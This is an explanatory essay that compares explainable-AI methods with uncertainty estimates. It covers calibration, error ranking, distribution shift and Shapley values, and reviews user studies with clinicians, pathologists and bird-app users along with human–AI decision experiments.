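# Explanations or uncertainty estimates: do people who ask for explainable AI need to know when a model does not know?

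## The claim and the terms it depends on

A machine-learning model is a program that developers fit to past examples so that it can produce outputs for new inputs, such as a diagnosis for an X-ray, a decision on a loan application, or an answer to a question. In many such models, especially deep neural networks, the calculation uses millions of numbers that no person chose, and nobody can follow it by eye. Explainable AI is the field of research that tries to give people reasons for the outputs. Uncertainty quantification is a separate field that tries to estimate how likely each output is to be wrong. Most research on making models transparent has gone into explanations, but some researchers think uncertainty estimates would better meet the needs of many of the people who ask for explanations.

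### Kinds of explanation

An explanation is information about why a model gave an output or how it works in general. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) distinguished transparent models from post-hoc explanations. A transparent model is simple enough for a person to read directly, such as a short table that adds up points for age, blood pressure and so on. In the strictest sense, a person given the input and the model's parameters can work through every calculation in a reasonable time. A post-hoc explanation comes from applying a separate method to an opaque model after training. One widely used type is feature attribution, which gives each part of the input, such as a patient's age or a shadow on a scan, a share of the credit for the output.

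A model's transparency depends on its size as well as its type. Lipton points out that a linear model with a great many inputs, or a very deep decision tree, can be harder to understand than a compact neural network. Readable weights can also mislead. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

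An explanation can concern a single output (a local explanation) or the whole model (a global one). Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, expect people to need these for different purposes. Someone whose loan application was rejected wants the reasons for that decision. Someone checking a model for bias needs to know its general patterns, as does an astronomer who hopes to use a model to learn how galaxies form.

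### The case for uncertainty estimates

Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues (2021) begin *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* by criticizing their own field for treating explanation as if it were the whole of transparency. A user who knows the reasons for an output may still be unable to tell whether it is wrong, or whether the model has learned enough to do the task at all.

The argument is strongest for wrong answers. A model produces its wrong answers by the same process as its correct ones, so a faithful explanation of that process may look the same in both cases. A highlighted patch on a scan shows a radiologist which pixels mattered, but the radiologist still has to work out alone whether they should have. The radiologist wanted to know how far to trust the output, and a reliable statement that one in five outputs like it is wrong addresses that directly.

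The radiologist can also use the estimate to decide what to report. Bhatt and colleagues use the example of a tool that estimates the probability of breast cancer, and suppose that missing a cancer is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. Under decision theory, the radiologist should choose the report with the lower expected loss. If the probability of cancer is p, reporting "healthy" has an expected loss of 100p and reporting "cancer" has an expected loss of 1 − p. The second is lower whenever p is above 1/101, or about 1%. No list of influential features yields that threshold. But the calculation depends on p being right. If a model outputs 0.5% where the true rate is 3%, the radiologist will send home patients who should have stayed.

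Uncertainty comes from two sources that need different remedies. Aleatoric uncertainty is noise that more data of the same kind would not reduce, such as the unreliability of a medical test. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little data to settle which model is right, so more data reduces it. If a training set contains few young patients, a cancer model may make more errors on them, and a method that measures epistemic uncertainty should give high values for them. A developer could respond by collecting more records from young patients. If the uncertainty comes from a noisy test, using another test would help more.

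Bhatt and colleagues are not quite consistent about how strong their claim is. Their abstract calls uncertainty a "complementary" form of transparency, while their introduction calls it an "alternative" one. Only the weaker claim, that uncertainty is complementary, has much support in the paper, which reviews several literatures and contains no experiment comparing explanations with uncertainty estimates. They also mention a method that identifies which parts of an input make a model uncertain. This method explains an uncertainty estimate, which would make little sense if one were a replacement for the other.

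Bhatt and colleagues also say that an uncertainty estimate must be well calibrated, or it gives people false information, and that its readers must understand it. In a survey they cite, about 20% of German and American participants could not say which of 1%, 5% and 10% was the biggest risk of getting a disease. People also misread probabilities expressed in words. Readers of a report by the UN's climate panel took "very likely" to mean a probability of around 60%, when the panel meant more than 90%.

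### When the goal is incomplete

Doshi-Velez and Kim had given a different account of why people want explanations. They accept that many systems need none, either because mistakes have no serious consequences or because long use has shown the system to be good enough. Their examples are ad servers, postcode sorting and aircraft collision avoidance. They argue that explanations are needed when the people who built a system could not write down everything they wanted from it. They call this incompleteness and explicitly distinguish it from uncertainty. An engineer can quantify and reason with even large uncertainty about a missile's position, but nobody can do the same for a requirement that was left out of the problem.

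Several situations fit the description. A scientist who wants to learn something new from a model cannot specify in advance what that knowledge would look like. The makers of a complicated machine cannot list every circumstance in which it might fail. A lender may want its model to be fair without having a complete definition of fairness. A clinical system may choose the treatment that best controls cholesterol without accounting for whether patients will stick to it. Its advice could then be bad even if its confidence that the treatment lowers cholesterol were perfectly accurate.

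Lipton had argued much the same a year earlier, that people ask for interpretability when the score a model is trained to maximise differs from what matters when the model is used. This is a serious objection to the claim about uncertainty, because an uncertainty estimate describes only the target in the training data. If that target is a poor proxy for what people care about, the estimate has the same problem.

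The two sides can classify the same case differently. Bhatt and colleagues describe an algorithm that used medical expenses as a proxy for illness and so severely underpredicted illness among Black patients. They class this as label noise, a form of aleatoric uncertainty, which a suitable noise model might correct. That works if someone already suspects the proxy and knows roughly how it goes wrong. Until then, the case is a clear instance of what Doshi-Velez and Kim call incompleteness. The model could predict expenses with excellent calibration, and its confidence scores still would not show which patients' illness it was underpredicting. Someone would have to notice that it was predicting expenses. Knowing what a model predicts, and from what, is closer to an explanation than to an uncertainty estimate.

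None of this shows that the available explanations work. In *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (2017), Lipton complained that researchers were proposing methods without asking what the interpretability was for, and that they blamed the opacity of neural networks for some problems that all supervised learning shares. Those criticisms are consistent with the argument that part of the demand for explanations is a demand for something else.

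Researchers debated whether machine learning needs interpretability on December 7, 2017, in Long Beach, California, during the machine-learning conference then known as NIPS. NeurIPS's listing, *Debate with Yann LeCunn, Patrice Simard, and Rich Caruana* (2017), names three of the four speakers. Simard and Caruana had helped to organise the symposium that hosted the debate, according to its proceedings, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017). LeCun, who then ran AI research at Facebook, argued that machine learning does not need interpretability and that testing is what counts in the end; people took aspirin long before anyone knew how it worked. Caruana answered that people can find some faults in the testing only if they can read the model, and he cited a pneumonia model that had learned to treat asthma as a sign of lower risk.

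That answer applies to uncertainty estimates as much as to accuracy. Developers check both against held-out records, which usually come from the same source as the training data. If those records contain a misleading pattern, the model can be accurate and well calibrated on them and still be unsafe to act on.

### Calibration

People often say that an uncertainty estimate should let a system "know what it doesn't know". CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, uses the phrase for systems that can recognise when they are more likely to make mistakes, such as a chatbot that displays a confidence score beside each answer. The phrase covers three separate properties: calibration, error ranking, and whether both hold up when the data change. A model can have one of these properties without the others.

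The usual introduction to calibration in deep learning is by Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. Take a classifier, that is, a model that picks one label from a fixed set. For each input it outputs a label Ŷ and a confidence score P̂, the estimated probability that the label is correct. If Y is the true label, the classifier is perfectly calibrated when

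P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

So if one collects 100 answers that each came with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 of them should be right. No finite test can check the formula exactly, because confidence varies continuously and few answers share precisely the same value. Testers therefore sort the answers into bins by confidence, for instance everything between 0.8 and 0.9, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers there. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of those gaps, weighted by how many answers fall in each bin:

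ECE = Σ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

n is the total number of answers, |Bₘ| is the number in bin m, acc is the share of that bin's answers that are correct, and conf is their average confidence. A perfectly calibrated classifier scores 0.

The measure is popular and easy to understand, but Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* that the result depends partly on where the tester draws the bins and becomes unreliable on small test sets. Averaging within a bin can also hide opposite errors. For example, a cancer model that is overconfident about young patients and underconfident about old ones may appear well calibrated.

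Guo and colleagues found that the neural networks of 2017 were substantially overconfident, unlike smaller networks from a decade or more earlier. They also found that temperature scaling, a very simple fix, worked well on most of their datasets. It divides the network's raw scores by a single constant, which the developer chooses using held-out data. This changes the network's confidence without changing the labels it predicts.

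### Calibration without error ranking

Error ranking is the ability to give wrong answers lower confidence than right ones. A model can be calibrated without having this ability, because the formula above averages over all the inputs that receive a given confidence score and so allows any mixture of easy and hopeless cases among them.

*What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?*, a post from the 2026 blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR, gives the example of an image classifier that is right half the time. Attaching a confidence of 50% to every answer would be perfectly calibrated, since half the answers are right, but it would not show which answers are wrong. Any confidence cut-off would either keep all the answers or discard them all.

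Now suppose that the confidence score is 80% on one half of the images and 20% on the other, and that both figures are accurate. Out of 100 images, the classifier still gets 50 wrong. But a user who discards the low-confidence half removes 40 of those errors, at the price of 10 correct answers, and is left with 50 answers of which 40 are right. The overall accuracy of the classifier has not changed, and neither has its calibration. The post has two further versions, one with weaker separation and one whose confidence is too high throughout:

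| Confidence on each half of the images | Actual accuracy on each half | Calibration error | Accuracy on the answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 50% and 50% | 0 | 50% (nothing to separate) |
| 60% and 40% | 60% and 40% | 0 | 60% |
| 80% and 20% | 80% and 20% | 0 | 80% |
| 90% and 70% | 80% and 20% | 0.30 | 80% |

The classifier in the last row is very poorly calibrated, since it gives 70% confidence to answers that are right only one time in five. But it separates good answers from bad exactly as well as the classifier in the row above, and a user who sets the cut-off at 80% gets the same benefit.

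But the user has to know where to put the cut-off. Suppose someone wants 80% accuracy and has no labelled cases to check against. The average confidence across all the images is (90 + 70) / 2 = 80%, so accepting everything looks safe, but half of what they accept will be wrong. With the calibrated version, they could have read the right cut-off from the scores. Calibration lets people estimate average accuracy, cost or profit without knowing the true answers. Someone who has labelled cases can set the cut-off by trial, and then error ranking is what matters.

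A bank that lends based on predicted defaults is in the same position. If its model is calibrated but cannot separate defaulters from other customers, the bank can accurately estimate that it has no profit to make.

The post traces some of the confusion to Guo and colleagues, who argued for calibration using the example of a diagnostic system that passes a patient to a human doctor when its confidence is low. Researchers call this deferral, and they call it abstention when a system simply declines to answer. Both depend on identifying the individual cases the system is likely to get wrong, which calibration does not guarantee.

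Some measures reflect both properties. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, so lower is better. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) splits the score into the unavoidable spread in the outcomes, minus a term for how well the predictions separate the cases, plus a term for miscalibration. The four classifiers in the table score 0.25, 0.24, 0.16 and 0.29. The overconfident classifier (0.29) therefore ranks below the one that gives 50% to everything (0.25). That is the wrong order for someone who plans to set a cut-off on labelled cases, because of the two, only the overconfident classifier is useful for finding errors.

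### When the data change

Calibration and error ranking describe how a model performs on a particular dataset. Distribution shift is a change between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner or a lender moves into a new region. It matters here because people most want a warning when the model's input is unlike its training data.

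Ovadia and colleagues tested a range of methods on text, advertising data and images, including photographs that they degraded in 16 ways at five levels of intensity. Confidence scores that temperature scaling had made accurate on ordinary test images became much less accurate as the distortion increased. Ensembles, which average several separately trained networks, held up better, and five networks gave most of the benefit. In a simpler experiment the researchers trained networks to read handwritten digits and then gave them images from another dataset altogether. Most of the methods produced high confidence for those as well. (Spotting such inputs is a problem of its own, with its own methods.)

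*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that current image models tend to be underconfident on familiar data, the reverse of what Guo and colleagues saw, and that they stay much better calibrated under shift than older networks. Roschewitz and colleagues reached a compatible result with 420 models and eight tasks, using real changes of scanner, patient population, laboratory staining and location instead of artificial distortions. Models that began as foundation models (large general-purpose networks that others adapt to a specific task) were consistently better calibrated than models trained from scratch. However, methods that improved calibration on shifted data often worsened it on familiar data, so a developer has to guess how much shift to expect.

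Starting from a large pretrained model does not guarantee that a classifier's confidence will be reliable. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers for a small classifier to use, on satellite and aerial images with simulated cloud, sensor noise and blur. On clean images the encoders were well calibrated, with average calibration errors below 0.04. Under the heaviest cloud, average accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.15, and calibration errors ranged from 0.32 to 0.82, nearly always because confidence was too high. Almost every image passed the confidence cut-off, so the classifiers rarely abstained even though they got the great majority of images wrong. The simulated cloud covered the whole scene at that level, so a human analyst might have done little better at naming what lay underneath, but would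 have seen that cloud was blocking the view.

Choosing the encoder that was best calibrated on clean images would not have helped much either. At the middle level of cloud, the ranking of encoders by calibration was almost unrelated to their ranking on clean images (a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order). Overconfidence grew more in encoders pretrained on satellite and aerial imagery, which might have been expected to cope best, than in those pretrained on ordinary photographs. Lehmann and colleagues found that temperature scaling and ensembles could not make up for the damage. A third remedy, replacing the small classifier with one that has uncertainty built in, roughly halved the calibration error under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images.

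## What doctors and other users ask for when they ask for an explanation

Whether uncertainty estimates would meet much of the demand for explanations depends partly on what people want, and several groups of researchers have asked them. Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019), in *What Clinicians Want*, interviewed ten doctors at a children's hospital in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department. They asked the intensive-care doctors to imagine a model that warned of an imminent cardiac arrest in a patient they had not been worried about, and the emergency doctors to imagine one that put a patient who seemed generally well into a high-risk category.

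The doctors mainly saw explanations as a way to justify their own decisions to patients and colleagues. Tonekaboni and colleagues drew up five classes of explanation from the doctors' answers: the features behind a prediction, similar patients, uncertainty, the changes in a patient's condition that led to the prediction, and a transparent design. The doctors saw a certainty score as a sort of explanation that would complement the prediction. They already had too many alarms to deal with, so they also suggested that the model raise an alarm only when its certainty score was above a high cut-off.

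This gives the claim some support, but the result is partly due to the method. Tonekaboni and colleagues had defined explainability as the attributes of a system that help clinicians adjust their trust in it, and a confidence score fits that definition as well as any explanation does. In the interviews, they also asked doctors whether knowing the model's confidence would make a difference, and asked similar questions about influential measurements and similar patients. The answers are therefore better evidence of which suggestions the doctors liked than of what they would have asked for unprompted.

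People in this and later studies wanted explanations for at least six purposes: to decide whether to accept an output, to learn where a model is weak, to find faults in it, to justify a decision to someone else, to contest a decision, and to learn about the world. An uncertainty estimate could in principle serve some of these purposes much better than others.

### Deciding whether to accept an output

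This is the purpose that an uncertainty estimate suits best, and some people ask for one unprompted. Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2022), in *Help Me Help the AI*, interviewed 20 users of Merlin, a phone app that identifies birds from photos and sound recordings. Before the researchers had shown them any explanations, eight users said they wanted the app to display its confidence. Another wanted a more general answer, such as "some kind of wren", when the app was unsure.

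The researchers then showed everyone mock-ups of four types of explanation, including heatmaps that coloured the parts of a photo that mattered most. Seven users said they would use explanations to decide when to trust the app. Five of those seven had already asked to see its confidence score, so they would use both for the same purpose.

In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) gave five Danish psychologists a tool that offered both explanations and uncertainty estimates. The psychologists screen applicants for online therapy, and the tool predicts from questionnaires which of four treatments an applicant needs. It draws a shape for each treatment. The shape's position shows the probability, and its width shows how uncertain that probability is. Charts underneath list the answers that counted for and against the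 prediction. The psychologists relied mostly on the shapes and expected to do the same in real screening, where they have little time. One would have passed a case to the whole team if the shapes overlapped too much.

Other people want to check the output for themselves. One Merlin user wanted the app to mark where in a recording it had detected each species, because several birds often sing at once. *Improving Workflow Integration with xPath* (2020) reports that pathologists likewise expect to be able to trace a diagnosis to the evidence for it. Someone who can judge such evidence may catch an error that a score would only have flagged as possible. A beginner who cannot tell two wrens apart will find the score more useful.

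### Learning where a model is weak

In *Hello AI*, Cai, Winter and colleagues (2019) interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them a model's predictions about prostate cancer. The pathologists wanted general facts about the model at the outset far more than they wanted the reasons for particular outputs. They asked about its known strengths and limitations, what its designers had optimised it for, and its point of view. They compared this to what they know about colleagues they ask for a second opinion.

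Much of this is a request for error rates. But when members of the same team wrote training material for the tool, they found that pathologists could not turn precision and recall, two standard measures of accuracy, into a strategy for using the model (Cai, Winter and colleagues, 2021, *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants*). One difficulty was that the pathologists did not know how often they made mistakes themselves. A pathologist inclined to call a cancer grade group 2 wanted to know how likely it was that this was too high, and how likely the model was to make the same mistake. Pathologists also asked how the model did on difficult material such as crushed tissue, and the team could not say at first because nobody had labelled those cases.

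The pathologists who later used the tool said one piece of advice was the most useful part of the training. If they were unsure between grade groups 1 and 2, and the model chose 1, they should consider its suggestion carefully to avoid grading too high. An uncertainty estimate can therefore serve this purpose in principle, if developers break it down by kinds of case that users recognise and compare it with the users' own errors. A confidence score beside each output provides neither the breakdown nor the comparison, and it leaves out some of what the pathologists asked for, such as who had labelled the training data and whether the model could see the patient's history.

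Four Merlin users wanted explanations to show them how to give the app better photos and recordings. A low confidence score would prompt them to try again, but they could not tell from it whether to change the angle or the light.

### Finding faults in a model

Before leading the 2021 paper that argued for uncertainty estimates, Umang Bhatt studied how organisations use explanations. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about 50 people in about 30 organisations. They found that most explanations went to the engineers who built the models, for use in debugging. People affected by the models' decisions rarely saw any, partly because the explanations often conflicted with what experts in the field understood. These conflicts helped engineers find mistakes but made the explanations awkward to show customers.

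About 20 of the interviewees were data scientists whose teams did not yet use explanation tools. They wanted to find the kinds of input their models did badly on, and to get an alert when incoming data drifted from the training data. Uncertainty estimates could help with both, but they would not explain why a model did badly, which the data scientists also wanted to know.

One company, for example, trained a model to detect raised cheeks in videos of drivers. The model relied on the mouth instead, because people usually raise their cheeks when they smile. If smiles and raised cheeks also occurred together in the test videos, the model's confidence scores would give the engineers no reason to suspect a shortcut, but an attribution that highlighted the mouth would.

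Some requests combine the two kinds of information. One organisation could already measure how far each feature had drifted, and wanted to compare that with how much each feature affected the model.

### Justifying and contesting decisions

A doctor who tells a patient that a model was 90% confident gives a reason to rely on the model but says nothing about the patient's condition. The Toronto doctors wanted to be able to point to clinical features that fitted accepted medical evidence. Some data scientists in the study by Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues had similar needs. One company wanted to give customers reasons for its underwriting decisions, and another had to answer complaints.

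Error rates can sometimes be enough justification. Arbelaez Ossa, Starke and colleagues (2022), in *Re-focusing explainability in medicine*, point out that doctors used general anaesthesia for many years without knowing exactly how it made people unconscious. They understood its risks and benefits, and patients accepted it on that basis. Good uncertainty estimates could likewise justify a hospital's general policy of following a model, but they would be less useful to a doctor who has to explain why a particular patient needs a biopsy.

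Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues cite Ploug and Holm's list of four things that patients should be able to find out so that they can contest a decision: how the system used their personal data, how it might be biased, how well it performs, and how large a part it played in the decision. An uncertainty estimate mainly addresses performance. It could show that a decision was close to a coin toss, which may be grounds for an appeal, but not that the decision was based on a wrong entry in the patient's record. A feature attribution might reveal the error, but it would not cover the whole list either.

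### Learning about the world

Fourteen of the 20 Merlin users hoped explanations would teach them to identify birds without the app, twice as many as wanted explanations to help them decide when to trust it. An uncertainty estimate cannot teach users to identify birds.

Many explanations cannot meet this need either. The users liked mock-ups that matched parts of their bird to parts of birds in other photos, much as birders do when they teach one another. Many found the heatmaps too coarse because they seemed to highlight the whole bird, and one user asked why a highlighted region was important. Two users worried that a convincing explanation of a wrong identification would teach people something false. A confidence score would be a useful addition because it could help learners see which explanations to be wary of.

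Kim and colleagues think users wanted to learn from Merlin because it can do something that most people would need a long time to learn. Users of a customer-service chatbot may not want to learn from it.

### From what people want to what they need

None of these interviews shows that people would make better decisions if they got what they asked for. Most of the groups were small and from medical settings, and the Toronto doctors were a convenience sample who already knew about AI tools. Kuo, Freethy and colleagues (2024), in *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence*, combined 44 studies, which included 689 interviewees and 402 focus-group participants, and still found patients under-represented. There is therefore little evidence about what people want when the decision is about them.

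Many of those 44 studies asked about hypothetical tools. In one about a tool already in use, 20 doctors and nurses at an American hospital were generally willing to trust a sepsis detector without fully understanding it. People may want more explanation from a tool they imagine than from one they have seen working.

Users may also express interest in an explanation without being willing to make much effort to get one. For each of ten types of question about Merlin's AI, most or all of the users surveyed said they either knew the answer or were curious about it. In interviews, half said they would not go far out of their way to find out. One preferred not to know, so as not to "ruin the mystique".

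Asking people how an explanation affected them has a similar weakness. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists at least a dozen studies that asked participants how confident they were in their decisions. But people can become more confident without becoming more accurate. One of the Danish psychologists trusted the tool more because it agreed with them, and then said that they and the tool might both be wrong.

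In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) tested a hospital staffing tool on nurses and shift planners. The tool forecast how much care patients would need and how many staff would be absent, with 95% prediction intervals, ranges meant to contain the true value 95% of the time. It also suggested changes to the rota, each with a short explanation such as "reduction of overstaffing". The intervals made participants less confident in their decisions, and participants often misread them. They generally liked the explanations, but these had no significant effect on their confidence or on whether they accepted the advice.

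Lower confidence may be appropriate, since a planner who learns that a forecast is uncertain ought to be less sure of a decision based on it. The misreading is more worrying. The Danish psychologists also confused the terms "confidence" and "uncertainty", but they read the shapes correctly, so presentation may be part of the problem. When uncertainty information is too complex, clinicians may ignore it and treat outputs as simply right or wrong, according to *Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics* (2026). The staffing study did not directly compare the two approaches, because the intervals applied to the forecasts and the explanations applied to the advice. The researchers also set the intervals by hand to suit the tasks.

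Anyone who argues that people ask for explanations but need uncertainty estimates is treating requests as a poor guide to needs, and so cannot put much weight on the eight Merlin users who asked for the model's confidence. Doctors' requests for feature attributions likewise do not show that attributions help them. To find out what helps, researchers have to measure the decisions people make with explanations and with uncertainty estimates.

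### Asking why the model disagrees

Defenders of explanations can reply that people who have a confidence score still ask why, especially when the model contradicts them. A senior emergency doctor in Toronto said that doctors would be nervous if a model departed from the clinical protocol and they did not know why. Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues cite interviews in which doctors wanted richer explanations when a prediction conflicted with their own judgment. The Danish psychologists could see the uncertainty display and still consulted the explanations. This is weak evidence because the interviewers had prompted them to do so, but one psychologist also complained that the explanation did not "tell the story why the item is important".

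They had good reason to ask, because when a clinician and a model disagree, either may have information that the other lacks. Kelly and colleagues saw examples of both. In one practice case that the psychologists found hard to assess, the patient's questionnaire totals were all low. Several of them learned from the explanation that the patient had reported having a phobia, which they had overlooked. One got the idea from the probability display alone. But the model could not read what applicants had written in their own words, which one psychologist considered the most informative part of an application. A psychologist should move towards the model's answer in the first situation and may need to move away from it in the second, even if the confidence score is the same.

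Calibration does not solve this. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of deteriorating, and 80 of them do. A doctor who has not seen the scores expects 70 to deteriorate, and 66 of those do. The doctor expects the other 30 to be fine, but 14 of them deteriorate. The model is perfectly calibrated across all 100 patients, but among those on whom the doctor disagrees with it, the true rate is about 47%.

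That 47% is itself an uncertainty estimate, and a hospital could calculate it if doctors recorded their opinions before seeing the model's. The advice to pathologists about grade groups 1 and 2 came from similarly comparing the model with pathologists working without it. Advocates of uncertainty estimates can therefore answer part of the objection if someone collects both the doctors' opinions and the outcomes. But the 47% is an average over 30 patients, and the psychologists could not have learned from such an average that this applicant had reported a phobia.

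## An income-prediction task: confidence scores against explanations

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, compared how people used confidence scores and explanations. Participants read a short profile of an American adult and guessed whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. They then saw information from a model that had done the same task, and chose whether to keep their own answer or take the model's.

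The profiles came from 1994 census data and listed eight attributes, including age, occupation and marital status. Beside each attribute, participants saw how many people in ten who shared it earned over $50,000 (for executives and managers, five). The researchers added these figures to give amateurs some of an expert's background knowledge. Participants received a fixed $3, gained 5 cents for each correct final answer and lost 2 cents for each wrong one.

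### The eight conditions

The first experiment varied whether participants saw the model's confidence, whether they saw its answer, and whether the model had access to marital status, the most informative attribute. The researchers assigned nine people from the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk to each of the eight resulting conditions, 72 in all. Participants who could not see the model's answer still had to decide whether to hand the case over to the model. Those who worked with the model that lacked marital status knew they had information it did not, although leaving out the attribute hardly affected its accuracy (83% on ordinary test data, against 84% for the full model).

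After 20 practice profiles, each participant judged 40 more. A model's confidence in its answer to a yes-or-no question ranges from 50% to 100%. The researchers used stratified sampling, dividing that range into five ten-point bands and drawing eight profiles from each, so that every participant saw many cases where the model was uncertain. This lowered the model's accuracy to 75%, which is what a calibrated model should score when its confidence is spread evenly over that range. The researchers had checked the calibration beforehand and found it very good. Participants saw the confidence as a frequency, for example that the model is right 8 times out of 10 on people similar to this one.

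### How a Shapley value divides the credit

For a second experiment, the researchers recruited nine more people and gave them an explanation of each prediction instead of a confidence score. It was a bar chart of Shapley values, a widely used kind of feature attribution. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised the method in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among members whose contributions depend on one another. When researchers apply it to a model, the attributes are the team, and the "winnings" are the difference between the model's output for this person and its average output. The calculation has four steps:

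1. Start with the model's average output, as if nothing were known about the person.
2. Reveal the attributes one at a time, in some order, and record how much each one changes the output. For attributes still hidden, average over the values they take in the data.
3. Repeat this for every possible order.
4. Average the changes recorded for each attribute. That average is its Shapley value.

Suppose a model uses only marital status and occupation. It gives an average person a 25% chance of a high income. This rises to 45% given only that the person is married, to 40% given only that they are a manager, and to 70% given both.

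| Order | Credit to marriage | Credit to occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Marriage first | 45 − 25 = 20 | 70 − 45 = 25 |
| Occupation first | 70 − 40 = 30 | 40 − 25 = 15 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 25 | 20 |

Marriage earns more credit when it comes second because, in this invented model, it matters more for managers. Averaging over the orders settles which attribute gets the credit for that interaction. With eight attributes there are 40,320 orders, so software usually relies on shortcuts or estimates. The general formula for attribute i, out of n attributes, is

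φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of attributes that leaves out i, and v(S) is the model's output when only the attributes in S are known. The fraction is the share of orderings of the attributes in which exactly the members of S come before i.

The values always add up to the difference, here 25 + 20 = 70 − 25. The chart in the experiment also had a bar for the starting point, so participants could in principle have worked out the model's confidence by adding up the bars. If the bars for a high income and the bars for a low one nearly cancelled out, the model was close to guessing.

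### Effects on reliance and accuracy

To measure reliance, the researchers counted how often participants gave up their own answer when the model's was different. In the blind conditions, they counted how often participants handed the case over to the model. Without confidence scores, these rates were about the same in all five confidence bands. With scores, participants followed the model significantly more often when its confidence was above 80%, and if anything slightly less often when it was below 60%. This happened whether or not they could see the model's answer. Knowing that the model lacked marital status made no detectable difference.

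The people who saw Shapley values behaved like those who saw no extra information. They followed the model about equally often at every confidence level, and less often overall than the people who saw confidence scores. Zhang and colleagues suspect that participants checked whether the longest bars made sense but did not add the bars up. Marital status was the main reason for predicting a high income even in some predictions the model was least sure of, and it seems a sensible reason however confident the model is.

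Neither confidence scores nor explanations made participants' final answers significantly more accurate. In the first experiment, participants working on their own were correct about 65% of the time, compared with 75% for the model.

The evidence on explanations is much weaker than the evidence on confidence scores. The researchers measured the effect of confidence scores on reliance across all 72 people in the first experiment. For explanations, they separately recruited nine people and compared them with two groups of nine from that experiment. A comparison that small could easily miss a moderate benefit, and the explanation group's slightly lower accuracy may be due to chance. The researchers also tested only one chart design.

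### Why better-judged reliance did not raise accuracy

Confidence scores led people to rely on the model at more suitable times, but their answers did not improve. The researchers' explanation is that the same cases were hard for both people and the model. When the model's confidence was high, participants had usually already reached the same answer, so there were few disagreements to settle. When it was low, participants' guesses were no better than the model's.

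When a person and a model disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right, so any difference between their scores comes from the questions they disagree on. For example, if the model gets 56 out of 100 profiles right in the lowest band, a person gets 52, and they disagree on 40, the model must be right on 22 of those and the person on 18. On average, participants were less accurate than the model in every band, so a rule based only on the confidence score could do no better than always taking the model's answer, which would score 75%. To beat that, participants would have needed some sense of which of their own answers were likely to be right.

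There was also little room for improvement below 75%. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists the accuracy of people and model together in this task as 73%, so confidence scores could have added about two points at most. The lack of improvement is therefore weak evidence about tasks in which people and models make different mistakes.

### Adding explanations to confidence scores

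Bansal and colleagues saw a related problem in earlier studies that reported benefits from explanations. In each study, the model alone was more accurate than people alone or people working with the model. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people scored 51%, the model 87%, and the two together about 75%. In that setting, an explanation that persuaded people to agree with the model more often would raise their accuracy, even if it didn't help them spot its errors.

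Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions that the model answered about as accurately as people did. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. Everyone who had the model's help saw its answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. The explanation was a set of highlighted words or phrases for reviews, and a supporting argument of at most two sentences, written by a person, for logic questions.

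People working with the model were more accurate than either alone on all three tasks, but adding explanations to the confidence score did not significantly improve accuracy. On beer reviews, unaided people scored 82% and the model 84%. People who saw the model's answer and confidence scored 89%, and those who also saw highlights for that answer scored 88%. Explanations tended to make people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Participants preferred explanations written by a person to automatic ones, but were no more accurate with them.

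Book reviews were an exception to the harm from explanations. When the model was wrong about a review, people who saw an explanation for its answer were about five points more accurate than those who saw only its confidence. Most of the reviews the model got wrong were ones that most people got right unaided, so participants may have learned to be suspicious of it.

This is evidence that ordinary explanations add little to a confidence score, and it is much stronger than nine people can provide. It does not show that the confidence score itself helped, because no group saw the model's answer alone. In written comments, 22% of participants said they had used the confidence score, and some described a personal cut-off, such as trusting the model when its confidence was above 85%. The highlights and arguments got more mentions, from 42% of those who had them, but only about 5% said they had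 used them to check the model's reasoning.

### An average over 106 experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI help did 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g) better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI.

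Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference to this. Compared with the better of the two alone, the average was −0.25 in experiments with explanations and −0.21 in those without. It was higher with confidence scores (−0.12) than without them (−0.29), but compared with people alone, the average was slightly lower with confidence scores (0.59) than without them (0.66).

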